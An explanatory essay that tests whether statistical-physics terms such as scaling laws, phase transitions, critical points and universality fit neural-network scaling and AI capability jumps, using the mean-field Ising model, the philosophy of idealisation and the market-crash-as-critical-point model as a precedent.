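# Testing physics analogies for neural scaling and capability jumps

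## Physics terms borrowed to describe AI progress

People who measure or forecast progress in artificial intelligence often borrow terms from statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the behaviour of its many particles. They call the steady fall in a language model's error as the model grows a scaling law. They describe a sudden gain in some skill as a phase transition or a critical point, and a regularity that recurs in networks of different designs as universal. Each of these terms has an exact meaning in physics and implies several measurable consequences, but in writing about AI its use ranges from a technical claim to a figure of speech.

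The habit of describing AI progress in physics terms goes back to physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, summarizes Anderson's argument that large aggregates of particles require new concepts that ordinary classical and quantum mechanics do not supply. Physicists later applied their tools to machine learning. Jared Kaplan, who wrote his Harvard doctorate on holography and worked on quantum gravity, joined OpenAI in 2019. He co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), which reported that language models improve steadily as their size, data and computing power grow. His training helps explain the vocabulary, but it is not evidence that the physics applies to AI.

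Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took up Anderson's theme in a 2022 essay on the future of AI, where he distinguished "emergence" from "phase transition", terms that others run together. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, including gradual changes such as the growth of specialised work in larger societies. In the same year, Wei and colleagues defined an "emergent ability" more narrowly, as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Steinhardt reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes, such as uranium starting a chain reaction once there is enough of it. Yet he also counts four "phase transitions" in the history of AI, and one of them, the rise of machine learning as storage became cheap in the 1980s and 1990s, took a decade or more. The distinction is still sound. In his survey *Emergence*, the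 condensed-matter physicist McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the parts lack, and adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

### The magnet

Nearly all the terms come from one physical example, the Ising model, which is a deliberately simplified picture of a magnet. Every site of a lattice has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. Heat disrupts this alignment by flipping spins at random. Temperature T is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. The average spin, or magnetisation m, is the order parameter, the measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. It is zero when equal numbers of spins point up and down, and it approaches 1 or −1 when almost all of them point the same way.

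Computing m exactly is hard, because every spin's neighbours fluctuate. Mean-field theory, which Pierre Weiss developed for magnets, replaces the neighbours by their average. A lone spin in a magnetic field h has the average value tanh(h/T), where T is in units of energy and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Now let the field come only from the neighbours. Their average is m, and if J is the coupling summed over all of them, the field is Jm. The average spin then has to satisfy

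m = tanh(Jm/T).

Near m = 0 the right-hand side rises with slope J/T. When T is greater than J the slope is below 1, and m = 0 is the only solution. When T is less than J two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative. Zero still solves the equation, but it has a higher free energy, the quantity that a system at fixed temperature minimises, so the magnet settles into one of the other two. The transition therefore sits at T = J. For small m the approximation tanh x ≈ x − x³/3 gives the magnetisation just below it:

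m ≈ √3 × (1 − T/J)^(1/2).

This is a power law in the distance from the transition. Its exponent, 1/2, is a critical exponent, which physicists write as β. Solving the full equation numerically shows how far from the transition the power law holds.

| Temperature (T/J) | m from the full equation | m from the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | none |
| 0.999 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.99 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
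| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 0.958 | 1.225 |

The two columns agree to three decimals within one per cent of the transition temperature. At half that temperature, the power law gives an average above 1, which is impossible for a set of +1s and −1s.

The magnet has both of the main kinds of phase transition. At T = 0.9J, its magnetisation flips from +0.525 to −0.525 when an external field changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Such a jump in the order parameter defines a first-order transition, and boiling water is a familiar example. The jump is about a third as large at 0.99J and vanishes at the critical point, T = J. When the magnet cools through this point without an external field, its magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, so the transition is continuous. The power laws of critical phenomena belong to continuous transitions. A writer who calls an abrupt capability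 jump a phase transition and then expects critical exponents from it is confusing first-order transitions with continuous ones.

Close to the critical point, the magnet also becomes extremely sensitive to an external field. With a small field h, the equation becomes m = tanh((Jm + h)/T), and above the transition its solution is roughly m = h/(T − J). The ratio m/h, called the susceptibility, grows without limit as T falls towards J. A field of 0.001J produces a magnetisation of 0.001 at T = 2J and of about 0.14 at T = J. *Lecture Notes in Statistical Mechanics and Mesoscopics* (2011) derives the exponents γ = 1 for the growth of the susceptibility and δ = 3 for the response at the critical point, where m grows as the cube root of h.

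This sensitivity comes from the correlation length ξ, which is roughly the size of the patches in which spins agree. In many systems the correlation between two spins decays exponentially with the distance between them, and, as *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) explains, the rate of that decay defines ξ. The correlation length grows as |T − Tc|^(−ν), where Tc is the critical temperature and ν is another exponent, and it is infinite at Tc. Patches of every size then coexist, so the system has no typical scale, and a small change in one place affects spins arbitrarily far away.

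Mean-field theory reproduces this picture, but many of its numbers are wrong. Kadanoff recounts that van der Waals, who built a similar theory for fluids in 1873, knew that the density jump measured near the critical point fitted an exponent of about 1/3, not the 1/2 his theory predicted. On a square lattice, where each spin has four neighbours, mean-field theory puts the transition temperature at 4 times the coupling between a single pair of spins, but the exact value is about 2.27 times. For a one-dimensional chain, the theory predicts a transition at a temperature above zero, although none exists there. McKenzie notes that the theory's exponents are correct in four or more dimensions.

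### Universality and the infinite system

*Idealizations and analogies* (2021) lists binary alloys near their ordering transition, fluids near their critical point and magnets with a single preferred axis as systems that share one set of measured exponents, though they are chemically unrelated. Such systems form a universality class. Superfluid helium belongs to a different one. According to Kadanoff, the main elements in the modern classification are the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter. Algebraic relations also tie the exponents together, so that two of them determine the rest. In mean-field theory, for example, β = 1/2 and δ = 3, so the relation γ = β(δ − 1) gives γ = 1. Two systems that both follow power laws therefore do not belong to the same class unless their exponents agree, preferably several of them.

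The renormalisation group explains why different systems can share the same exponents. The method divides the lattice into small blocks, replaces each block with one spin that represents its majority, and works out which couplings between the new spins would reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones. Repeating these steps discards more detail and changes the couplings each time. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) describes the result as a flow through a space of possible theories, in which some interactions become negligible at large distances however strong they were at short ones. Systems that start far apart in this space can reach the same fixed point, a description that repeating the steps leaves unchanged. The flow near the fixed point determines the exponents, so these systems share them.

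Strictly, all of this holds only for infinite systems. The thermodynamic properties of a finite magnet come from a finite sum of smooth exponential functions, which has no singularity, so Kadanoff amends Anderson's phrase in a section heading to "infinitely more is different". A real magnet has so many atoms that the smoothing is invisible. In a small simulated magnet, the magnetisation rises steeply but smoothly, and the rise sharpens as the lattice grows. A crossover, by contrast, stays smooth however large the system becomes. A steep curve from a system of one size cannot show whether the change is a phase transition or a crossover, so physicists compare several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

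### Loss, compute and scores

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters over a large body of text so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

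Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to the right answer and computes minus its natural logarithm; the loss is the average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39, and lower is better. Since no reader can fully predict what a writer will put next, the loss does not fall to zero, and a fit has to allow for a floor. The basic neural scaling law is

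L = L0 + A C^(−α),

where L0 is the irreducible loss, the floor that the fitted loss approaches as model, data and compute grow without limit; A is a constant; and the exponent α sets how fast the rest shrinks. Other versions put the number of parameters or tokens in place of C.

As a hypothetical example, suppose L0 = 2, α = 0.1 and the starting loss is 3. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.79, a hundred times to 2.63 and a thousand times to 2.50. Each tenfold increase removes about 21% of the remaining excess over the floor, L0. When plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, L − L0 is a straight line, while L flattens as it nears the floor.

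A benchmark score, unlike the loss, measures the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. It depends on how the test's designers count partly correct answers. Capability jumps are steep rises in a measured ability over a small change in scale, training time or model generation, and they usually appear in benchmark scores. A smooth law for the loss does not by itself determine how any one score will change.

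### Power laws without a critical point

The magnet's order parameter follows (Tc − T)^β, a power of the distance from a special temperature, and the table above shows how quickly the formula fails away from that temperature. The excess loss follows C^(−α), a power of compute itself, over many orders of magnitude. No particular value of C stands out, and the straight line on a log-log plot appears without tuning the training run to a special budget. If the critical point were placed at infinite compute, where the excess loss vanishes, the analogy would still need a quantity that corresponds to the correlation length and grows as compute increases, and a measured relation between that quantity's exponent and α.

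A power law alone is weak evidence of criticality, because many ordinary processes produce one. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reviews examples from city sizes to solar flares and reports the conventional view that different mechanisms are at work in different cases. Even random typing produces a power law of word frequencies, because the frequency of any particular "word" falls exponentially with its length while the number of possible words grows exponentially. Rich-get-richer growth, in which cities gain residents or papers gain citations in proportion to how many they already have, also produces a power law.

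Even a magnet can produce a power law unrelated to its critical point. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* includes a simulation of a 128 × 128 Ising lattice at a temperature of 2.5 times the pair coupling, above the transition at 2.27. The fractional change in magnetisation from one measurement to the next had a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.98 ± 0.04. The tail appeared because calculating the fractional change involves dividing by the magnetisation, which repeatedly passes close to zero above the transition.

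Explanations that rely on a critical point are in general weakened by the need to tune the system to that point. *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, acknowledges that physical systems at a critical point show power laws, but concludes that this explains little about the power laws observed in nature, where usually nothing does the tuning. Self-organised criticality is a known way around this objection, because the system's own dynamics drive it to the critical point. In a model forest, for example, trees fill the gaps until they form one connected mass, lightning burns that mass away, and the density stays near the threshold at which such a mass forms. Anyone who makes the same claim for neural networks has to identify the feedback that drives them to a critical point.

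Newman's power laws are distributions, which describe how often large values occur. He explicitly excludes relations between two quantities, such as the inverse-square law of gravity, and a neural scaling law is such a relation. His mechanisms therefore do not map one by one onto neural scaling laws, and the case that these laws have a non-critical origin needs evidence from neural networks themselves.

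Two 2026 papers examine where neural scaling laws come from. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, to predict random walks on graphs, where each step leads to a randomly chosen neighbouring node. Scaling laws appeared even when the correlations in the data contained no power law. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the amount of data is the limit. They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as the tokens get farther apart, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context lengthens. From these two rates, neither of which involves a special value of training compute, they derived the scaling exponent with no free parameters. It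 matched the scaling of small models trained on two collections of text.

A third experiment connects scaling laws with a critical point, but not in the way the analogy suggests. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) reports on models trained on simulated or measured quantum data from arrays of Rydberg atoms, whose state depends on the detuning of a laser. With the architecture and training procedure held fixed, a power law in dataset size plus a floor described the loss accurately when the atoms were near their critical point, and much less well far from it. The paper suggests that this is because data from near the critical point have statistical structure on many scales at once. This critical point is a property of the atoms that generated the data and is reached by changing the detuning, whereas the variable in the scaling law, the amount of training data, has no critical value.

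## Stating what the analogy claims and what it idealises

Physicists can tune a laser to bring Rydberg atoms to their critical point, and they can check whether the atoms have reached it. The claim that "reasoning underwent a phase transition" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify what to vary or what to measure, so no result would count against it. Most readers will take it to mean that a score rose quickly, which may well be true but has little to do with phase transitions in physics.

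To make the sentence testable, its author has to choose a control parameter, an order parameter and a measure of system size, and then say how they depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory trains networks on multi-step arithmetic. The control parameter could be the number of different problems in the training set, the order parameter the share of new problems that a network solves, and the size the network's width (the number of units in each layer). The claim would then be that the share solved rises from near zero to near one once the training set passes a critical number of problems, and that this rise happens over a narrower range of training-set sizes in wider networks. If the rise is just as gradual in wide networks as in narrow ones, the claim is false and the change is a crossover. The claim also fails if the supposed critical number never settles as the networks widen. This example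 covers only one kind of arithmetic, so a claim about reasoning in general would need the same result on several unrelated tasks.

### Description, prediction and explanation

A well-specified claim can still be weak or strong. The weakest is the descriptive claim that a formula from physics fits the data. The way to test it is to compare the formula's errors over a stated range with those of rival formulas that have as many adjustable constants. A stronger, predictive claim is that the formula forecasts data that nobody used to fit it. This requires a held-out test, and the most convincing kind is a forecast about a larger model, published before anyone trains it.

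An explanatory claim is that the physical mechanism, or an equivalent one, is at work. Supporting it requires identifying the interacting parts, measuring how strongly they interact, and showing that changing the interaction moves the transition by the amount the theory predicts. In the mean-field magnet, for example, doubling the coupling J doubles the transition temperature.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from recurring cycles without knowing what causes an eclipse. Mean-field theory correctly traces magnetism to the alignment of neighbouring spins but gets the exponents of real magnets wrong. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall, 2017) discusses a model of crashes that assumes a power law taken from the magnet's susceptibility instead of deriving it from the behaviour of traders. A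 good fit to prices would support the formula, but the model's claim that traders imitate one another needs separate evidence.

### Same equations or similar causes

The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished formal from material analogies in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Two systems have a formal analogy when equations of the same form describe them. For example, a pendulum and an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor can oscillate according to the same equation, even though their parts are different. A material analogy also requires similar parts and causes. Gas molecules resemble billiard balls in this way, since both move, collide and exchange momentum. Hesse also separated the features that two systems are known to share from those known to differ, and called the features that nobody has settled yet the "neutral analogy". These are the useful ones for research because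 they suggest what to test.

A formal analogy is enough to borrow a calculation and often to make predictions. An explanatory claim needs more, because it is about what produces the behaviour. The table shows how far the correspondence between a magnet and a language model goes.

| Role in the theory | Magnet | Candidates in a language model | Is there an agreed counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | Temperature T | Training compute, amount of data, number of parameters, training steps | No; several candidates, which often change together |
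| Order parameter | Magnetisation m | A benchmark score, or some measure of the network's internal activity | No |
| System size | Number of spins N | Parameters, width, depth, length of the text | No |
| Interactions | Coupling J, the same for all neighbours | Weights, which training adjusts individually | No |
| Quantity minimised | Free energy | Loss | Partly; training usually stops before reaching a minimum |
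| Correlation length | Size of the patches in which spins agree | Distance over which tokens, units or layers influence one another | No |
| Infinite limit | N grows while T and J stay fixed | Depends on the choice of size | No |

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) raise two of these gaps in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They doubt that the abilities of language models have clear phases at all. They also point out that temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis of a capability chart stands for something high-dimensional, either a vast body of interdependent text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both. A defender of the analogy could reply that a magnet also has a great many interdependent spins, and that temperature summarises their surroundings well. Physicists have established this for magnets. Two identical magnets in equilibrium at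 the same temperature and field have the same bulk properties up to the direction of their magnetisation, but two models trained with the same compute on different text may have quite different abilities.

Test scores also differ from the order parameter of a magnet. Above the transition temperature, a magnet's average magnetisation is zero because the equations favour neither up nor down. No similar symmetry keeps a model's score near zero on a hard test. The model could be improving steadily in ways the test is too coarse to register, so a low score alone is not evidence of a separate phase.

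Physicists have modelled the interactions in neural networks in two ways. One treats the activity of the units as the spins and the weights as the couplings between them. The other treats the weights as the spins, and the training data determine how they interact. The choice affects every other row. A layer that connects 1,000 units to another 1,000 has a million weights, so N could be in the thousands or the millions depending on this choice alone.

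### How sharp a finite transition can be

According to Menon and Callender in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, thermodynamics defines a phase transition as a singularity in the free energy, a point where its curve stops being smooth. No finite system has such a singularity, so the definition taken literally implies that water boiling in a kettle is not a phase transition. Physicists were slow to accept that their theory needed infinite systems, and Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) recount in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* that Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a meeting in 1937.

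How much the finite size of a magnet matters in practice is a question with a numerical answer. Take a mean-field magnet of N spins in which every spin interacts equally with every other, with no external field. The probability of finding it with magnetisation m is proportional to exp(−Nφ), and for temperatures close to the transition

φ ≈ ½ t m² + m⁴/12, where t = 1 − J/T.

The variable t is the fractional distance from the transition, positive on the hot side and negative on the cold side. At t = 0, only the m⁴ term keeps the magnetisation near zero. Values of m are common as long as Nm⁴/12 is not much bigger than 1, so the typical magnetisation is about N^(−1/4). At that magnetisation, the term containing t contributes about t × N^(1/2) to the exponent. This is negligible when |t| is much smaller than N^(−1/2), and the magnet then behaves nearly the same on both sides of the transition.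 The would-be singularity is therefore rounded over a fractional temperature range of about N^(−1/2).

A gram of iron contains about 10^22 atoms, which gives a width of about 10^(−11). Iron loses its permanent magnetism at 1,043 kelvin, so if it followed mean-field theory, the rounding would cover about ten billionths of a degree, too little to notice. A simulated magnet of 10^4 spins has a width of about 10^(−2), which would be an easily visible ten degrees if its transition were also at 1,043 kelvin. Finite-size scaling uses this dependence on size. With 100 times as many spins, the rounded region should be ten times narrower.

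In magnets whose spins interact only with near neighbours, the rounding begins when the correlation length grows to about the size of the sample. Until then, as Butterfield and Bouatta explain, the measurements look as though the sample were infinite. Closer to the transition, what seemed to be an infinite peak turns out to be tall, narrow and finite. (They call this a finite-size "cross-over", a different sense of the word from the smooth steep change discussed here.)

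### The missing N

A network has no obvious N, and the usual evidence for capability jumps makes the difficulty worse. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If N is the number of parameters, these scores are plotted against N itself, and no variable corresponds to temperature. Enlarging a magnet at a fixed temperature sharpens a transition that happens at a particular temperature, but it does not carry the magnet through that transition. One remedy is to use a ratio, such as training examples per parameter, as the control parameter and hold it constant while the network grows.

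The three scores also give little information about how sharp the rise was. The score rose from 8% to 80% across a thirteenfold range of model sizes with no measurements in between, so the rise could have been abrupt or spread over the whole range.

The predicted sharpness of a transition depends heavily on what N counts. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model, has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide. If the N^(−1/2) rule applied, the fractional width would be about 0.1 with N as the number of layers, 0.009 with N as the width, and 0.000002 with N as the number of parameters. Nothing supports the rule for a network of this kind, and these numbers only illustrate how much is undecided. A claim that a model is "large enough" for a sharp transition is therefore incomplete without a stated measure of size.

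A suitable limit may also not exist. Butterfield and Bouatta admit that most physical systems do not have a well-defined one. There are many ways to take a limit for networks. One can widen the layers and keep their number fixed, add layers, or do both at some chosen rate, and the results may differ.

### Whether explanation needs infinity

The theory of phase transitions treats magnets as infinite, although real ones are finite, and philosophers have argued over what the infinite limit contributes. Some conclude that phase transitions cannot be reduced to the physics of particles, since the singularity exists only in an infinite system. Menon and Callender trace this conclusion to the view that the explanation needs the infinite limit. On that view, calling a capability jump a phase transition explains nothing until someone has defined the limit for neural networks and found a singularity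 in it.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, disagrees that the limit has to be physically real. He counts behaviour as emergent if it is novel and robust compared with some reference class, such as the behaviour of the individual parts. One can deduce the novel behaviour of a phase transition from the theory of the parts by letting N go to infinity, so emergence and reduction are compatible. But a weaker version of it, which is the one found in the world, already appears at finite N.

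Butterfield and Bouatta adopt Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if its free energy develops a singularity as its size is taken to infinity. One can also require that N be large or the curve steep, which rules out cases such as four spins in a square. "Large" and "steep" are vague, but Butterfield and Bouatta consider this as harmless as the vagueness of "boil". Applying the proposal to neural networks requires a measured curve that approaches a jump or a sharp corner as the networks get larger, so results from a single model are not enough.

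Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, goes further and argues that the infinite system is unnecessary. In his terms, an approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied, while an idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, whose properties supply such a description. Taking a limit can give a good approximation without giving a good idealisation. In Norton's example, an ellipsoid with a circular cross-section of radius 1 is stretched indefinitely along its axis. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. So 2.36 is a good approximation for very long ellipsoids, even though the infinite cylinder is a bad idealisation of them.

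One of the more troubling cases in physics is an infinite row of masses joined by springs. Norton shows that its equations allow it to start moving spontaneously, in violation of energy conservation, whereas a finite row stays at rest if nothing disturbs it. He argues that the renormalisation group avoids such trouble because it never uses an infinite system. It replaces blocks of spins with single spins, which reduces the number of spins by a fixed factor, and this makes sense only if the number is finite. The critical exponents therefore come from the limiting behaviour of finite systems. Norton reports that Craig Callender and Butterfield have likewise emphasised that real transitions are merely too rapid to distinguish from jumps.

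I find this the easiest position to apply to AI.

The analogy requires only a limiting curve and an estimate of how far networks of the size people actually train depart from it, not an actual infinite network. A theorem about infinitely wide networks is evidence about real ones only if large finite networks approach the behaviour it describes, and that needs checking separately for each property.

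### Whether a caricature can explain

A related dispute concerns how much detail an explanation may leave out. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that a "minimal model", a drastic caricature of a system, can explain that system's behaviour. Their main example is a simulated fluid in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal lattice according to simple rules. No real fluid is built this way, but averaging over many particles reproduces how a fluid flows through a pipe, with its speed falling along a parabolic curve from the middle to the walls.

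*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, which defends Batterman and Rice's position, stresses that the explanation does not come from the caricature's resemblance to the fluid. It sets out three questions they want answered: why the features common to all these systems are necessary for the behaviour, why the remaining details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features. For fluids, they hold that the renormalisation group provides the answers and leaves locality, conservation and symmetry as the features that matter.

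The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2015 that the caricature and the real fluid are two members of one universality class. If membership lets the caricature explain the fluid, it should also let the fluid explain the caricature, which no scientist would accept. He added that belonging to the class is itself a common feature, although Batterman and Rice deny that common features provide the explanation. He also saw no reason why an explanation must answer all three questions, since one can explain a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry without explaining where the symmetry comes from.

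The defence is that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern found across many different systems, and neither the caricature nor any particular fluid explains the other. This answers the charge of symmetry, but it also means that the caricature explains nothing about a particular fluid without the demonstration that the details are irrelevant. It is also disputed whether the renormalisation group can provide everything Batterman and Rice ask of it. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the method cannot answer the three questions, at least not by itself.

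The dispute bears on toy models of AI. Transformers trained on random walks, for instance, show scaling laws much like those of language models, but on either view this similarity alone doesn't explain the language models' scaling. For Batterman and Rice, the toy model would help to explain it only if someone showed why grammar, meaning and the other things that random walks lack make no difference to it. Lange's objection suggests that someone would instead have to identify the feature that both systems share and show that it produces the scaling.

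### Emergence inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard for emergence than a steep rise in a score, which is the common test. They require a new coarse-grained description of what happens inside the network, whether or not the change is abrupt. This description must use far fewer variables than the individual weights and activations and still predict the behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, can predict a flow from bulk quantities without tracking each molecule.

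They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold. In two of them, the system takes on a new organisation that permits a simpler description, either because components are added or because a control variable changes rapidly. The other three are that the system exploits compressed internal representations, that it discovers new basic elements with which to encode regularities, and that abilities acquired on one task help with others. Requiring only "at least some" of these makes the standard rather loose, so two researchers could apply it to the same network and disagree, though they would at least know what to look for.

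Emergence is also harder to establish in language models because they learn. In a crystal, complex behaviour arises from simple, nearly identical parts. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, and contrast it with the "knowledge-in" kind found in brains, economies and language models, which absorb structure from a complex environment. When training adjusts every component individually, it may have built a new ability piece by piece. They compare this to a program that works only once its last control loop is in place, so that its performance jumps although nothing has emerged. The training objective of a language model mentions only the next token, so nobody programmed arithmetic or syntax into it in the ordinary sense. But the standard requires that the network has reorganised itself, and the fact that an ability was unplanned does not show this.

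A transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible case of emergence through compression. However, they note that a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that it causes the network's predictions. The experiment did not increase scale, so even confirmed emergence would not be a phase transition in compute.

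They are less impressed by double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. Ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern. They find more promise in unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who measured the inside of a type of image-recognition network as well as its performance. The peak in the error coincides with a change in how the network encodes what it has learned, in which the spectrum that summarises its weights goes from exponential to scale-free.

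## The precedent of market crashes modelled as critical points

The Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette model is a physics analogy from finance that specifies both a mechanism and an equation, which descriptions of AI progress rarely do. It treats a stock market crash as a critical point that traders bring about by imitating one another. The model produced falsifiable forecasts and a formula that anyone can fit to prices, and researchers have argued over both for more than two decades.

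### From crash risk to price

The model begins with economics, not physics. In 2000 Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, in *Crashes as Critical Points*, considered an asset that pays no dividends, and for simplicity they ignored interest rates and investors' dislike of risk. In an efficient market, the price that investors expect tomorrow then equals today's price. Suppose that a crash would wipe out a fixed fraction κ of the price, and let h(t) be the hazard rate, the probability per day that the crash happens if it has not happened yet. The expected daily loss is κh, so on days without a crash the price has to grow at the rate κh to make up for it. Adding up this growth gives

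ln[p(t)/p(t0)] = κ ∫ h(s) ds, with the integral running from t0 to t.

If a crash would cut the price by 25% and has a 1% chance of happening today, the price must rise by 0.25% today. The price therefore climbs faster as the risk of a crash grows. Economists had used similar reasoning since the 1970s.

The analogy with physics concerns what drives h. Each trader belongs to a network of friends, relatives and colleagues, and tends to copy them but also receives a private signal. Copying creates order, as coupling between spins does in the Ising model, and private signals create disorder, as heat does. In the version that Jhun and colleagues analyse, the traders sit on a lattice and each is in either a "buy" or a "sell" state. Buyers and sellers usually balance. As the tendency to imitate strengthens, clusters of traders in the same state grow, until a small disturbance can tip much of the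 market into selling at once.

The model then gives the hazard rate the form of the magnet's susceptibility, with time in place of temperature:

h(t) ≈ B|t − tc|^(−α).

Here tc is the critical time, B is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. This formula is an assumption of the model, or an ansatz, as Jhun and colleagues call it. The expectation that traders become correlated over long distances before a crash motivates the formula but does not determine its form. Johansen and colleagues offer a short derivation from the equation dh/dt = C h^δ, with δ greater than 1, whose solution is the power law above with α = 1/(δ − 1). But any quantity that obeys this equation becomes infinite at a finite date, whether or not it has anything to do with traders. The derivation therefore replaces an assumed formula with an assumed equation. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit acknowledge in *Predicting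 Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that many models of imitation, though not all, have a critical transition of the required kind.

Putting the assumed hazard rate into the price equation gives ln p(t) ≈ A − D(tc − t)^β, where β = 1 − α, A is the logarithm of the price at tc and D = κB/β. The table shows the result for a hypothetical bubble with β = 1/2, D = 0.05 and κ = 0.25.

| Days before tc | Price, as a share of its value at tc | Growth per day | Chance of a crash per day |
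|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 25 | 78% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.25% | 5% |

Johansen and colleagues say that the crash is most probable at tc and not very likely earlier. The hazard rate peaks at tc, but the risk accumulates long before then. Of the hypothetical bubbles that reach the 400-day mark, about 86% would crash within the next 300 days. An early crash is unlikely only if the price rises by much less than it would fall in the crash.

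### Oscillations and the fitted formula

Before some crashes, prices rise in swings that become faster and faster. To reproduce them, the model lets the exponent α be a complex number. The imaginary part adds a cosine of the logarithm of the remaining time, and the price formula becomes

ln p(t) ≈ A − D(tc − t)^β [1 + C cos(ω ln(tc − t) + φ)].

These oscillations are log-periodic, meaning each is shorter than the one before by a factor of e^(2π/ω). With ω = 9 the factor is about 2, so peaks might come 400, 200, 100 and 50 days before tc. The formula has seven adjustable constants. C, ω and φ set the size, frequency and phase of the oscillations, and the other four are A, D, β and tc.

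A complex exponent typically arises in systems that look the same only under certain magnifications, such as a hierarchical network in which each trader influences several others, who each influence several more. As Jhun and colleagues explain, the modellers mostly argue backwards, inferring the complex exponent from the swings in prices and then a hierarchy of traders from the exponent. They were cautious about this last step, and *Modeling the Stock Market prior to large crashes* includes the caveat that the formula does not imply a strict hierarchy in the market. The physicists Laloux, Potters and colleagues (1999) were blunter in *Are financial crashes predictable?*, remarking that a lattice model which produced the oscillations had the necessary hierarchy "built-in by hand".

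### A bet on Japanese bonds

Much of the early evidence was retrospective. Johansen and colleagues found log-periodic patterns before the Wall Street crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987 and the Hong Kong crash of 1997. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit later suggested that the patterns had preceded every major crash of the previous two decades that followed an extended bubble.

Laloux and colleagues disclosed a failed forecast. In May 1995, Sornette privately told one of them, Jean-Pierre Aguilar, that a log-periodic analysis pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds. Aguilar bought put options, which gain value when prices fall, for the fund management company CFM. The crash never came, and the fund avoided a loss only through delicate trading. The preprint gives the purchase as $1 million, less than 1% of the money CFM managed, and dates the predicted crash to the end of May 1995. The journal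 article gives no sum and dates the predicted crash to the fall of 1995. The forecast failed on either date, but the discrepancy shows why forecasts need a public record.

Two physics papers that Sornette co-wrote had reported a winning bet on the market fall of October 1997, with a payoff of 5 to 1, but had not mentioned the Japanese failure. Laloux and colleagues inferred from the payoff that the market-implied probability of such a fall was about 20%. At that probability, someone with no skill who places two bets has a 36% chance of winning at least one.

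They also looked at what should have followed the October success. From 1994 onwards, the major lows of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 403, 182 and 97 days apart. Each gap was roughly half the previous one, so the next low should have come after about 48 days, and it came after 44. For the pattern to hold, the gaps had to keep shrinking until the sequence reached its end point, with the following low about 20 days later. That low did not appear, and the index reached a new high about a month after the October fall.

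Laloux and colleagues tested a related physics-inspired method, by Gluzman and Yukalov, on the S&P 500 from 1990 to early 1998. It forecast the next month's price less accurately than assuming that the price would not change. The method's average error was between 5.8% and 12.3%, depending on how many months of data it used, compared with 2.8% for the no-change assumption.

### How well prices determine the date

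A curve can follow past prices closely and still leave the crash date uncertain. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano fitted the formula to the 834 days before Hong Kong's 1987 crash and measured how much the error grew when they changed the constants. Changing some combinations of constants affected the error at least a billion times more than changing others. Models with this property are called sloppy, and the critical time, tc, was among the sloppiest constants. Moving tc barely changes the fit if one adjusts the frequency and phase of the oscillations to compensate.

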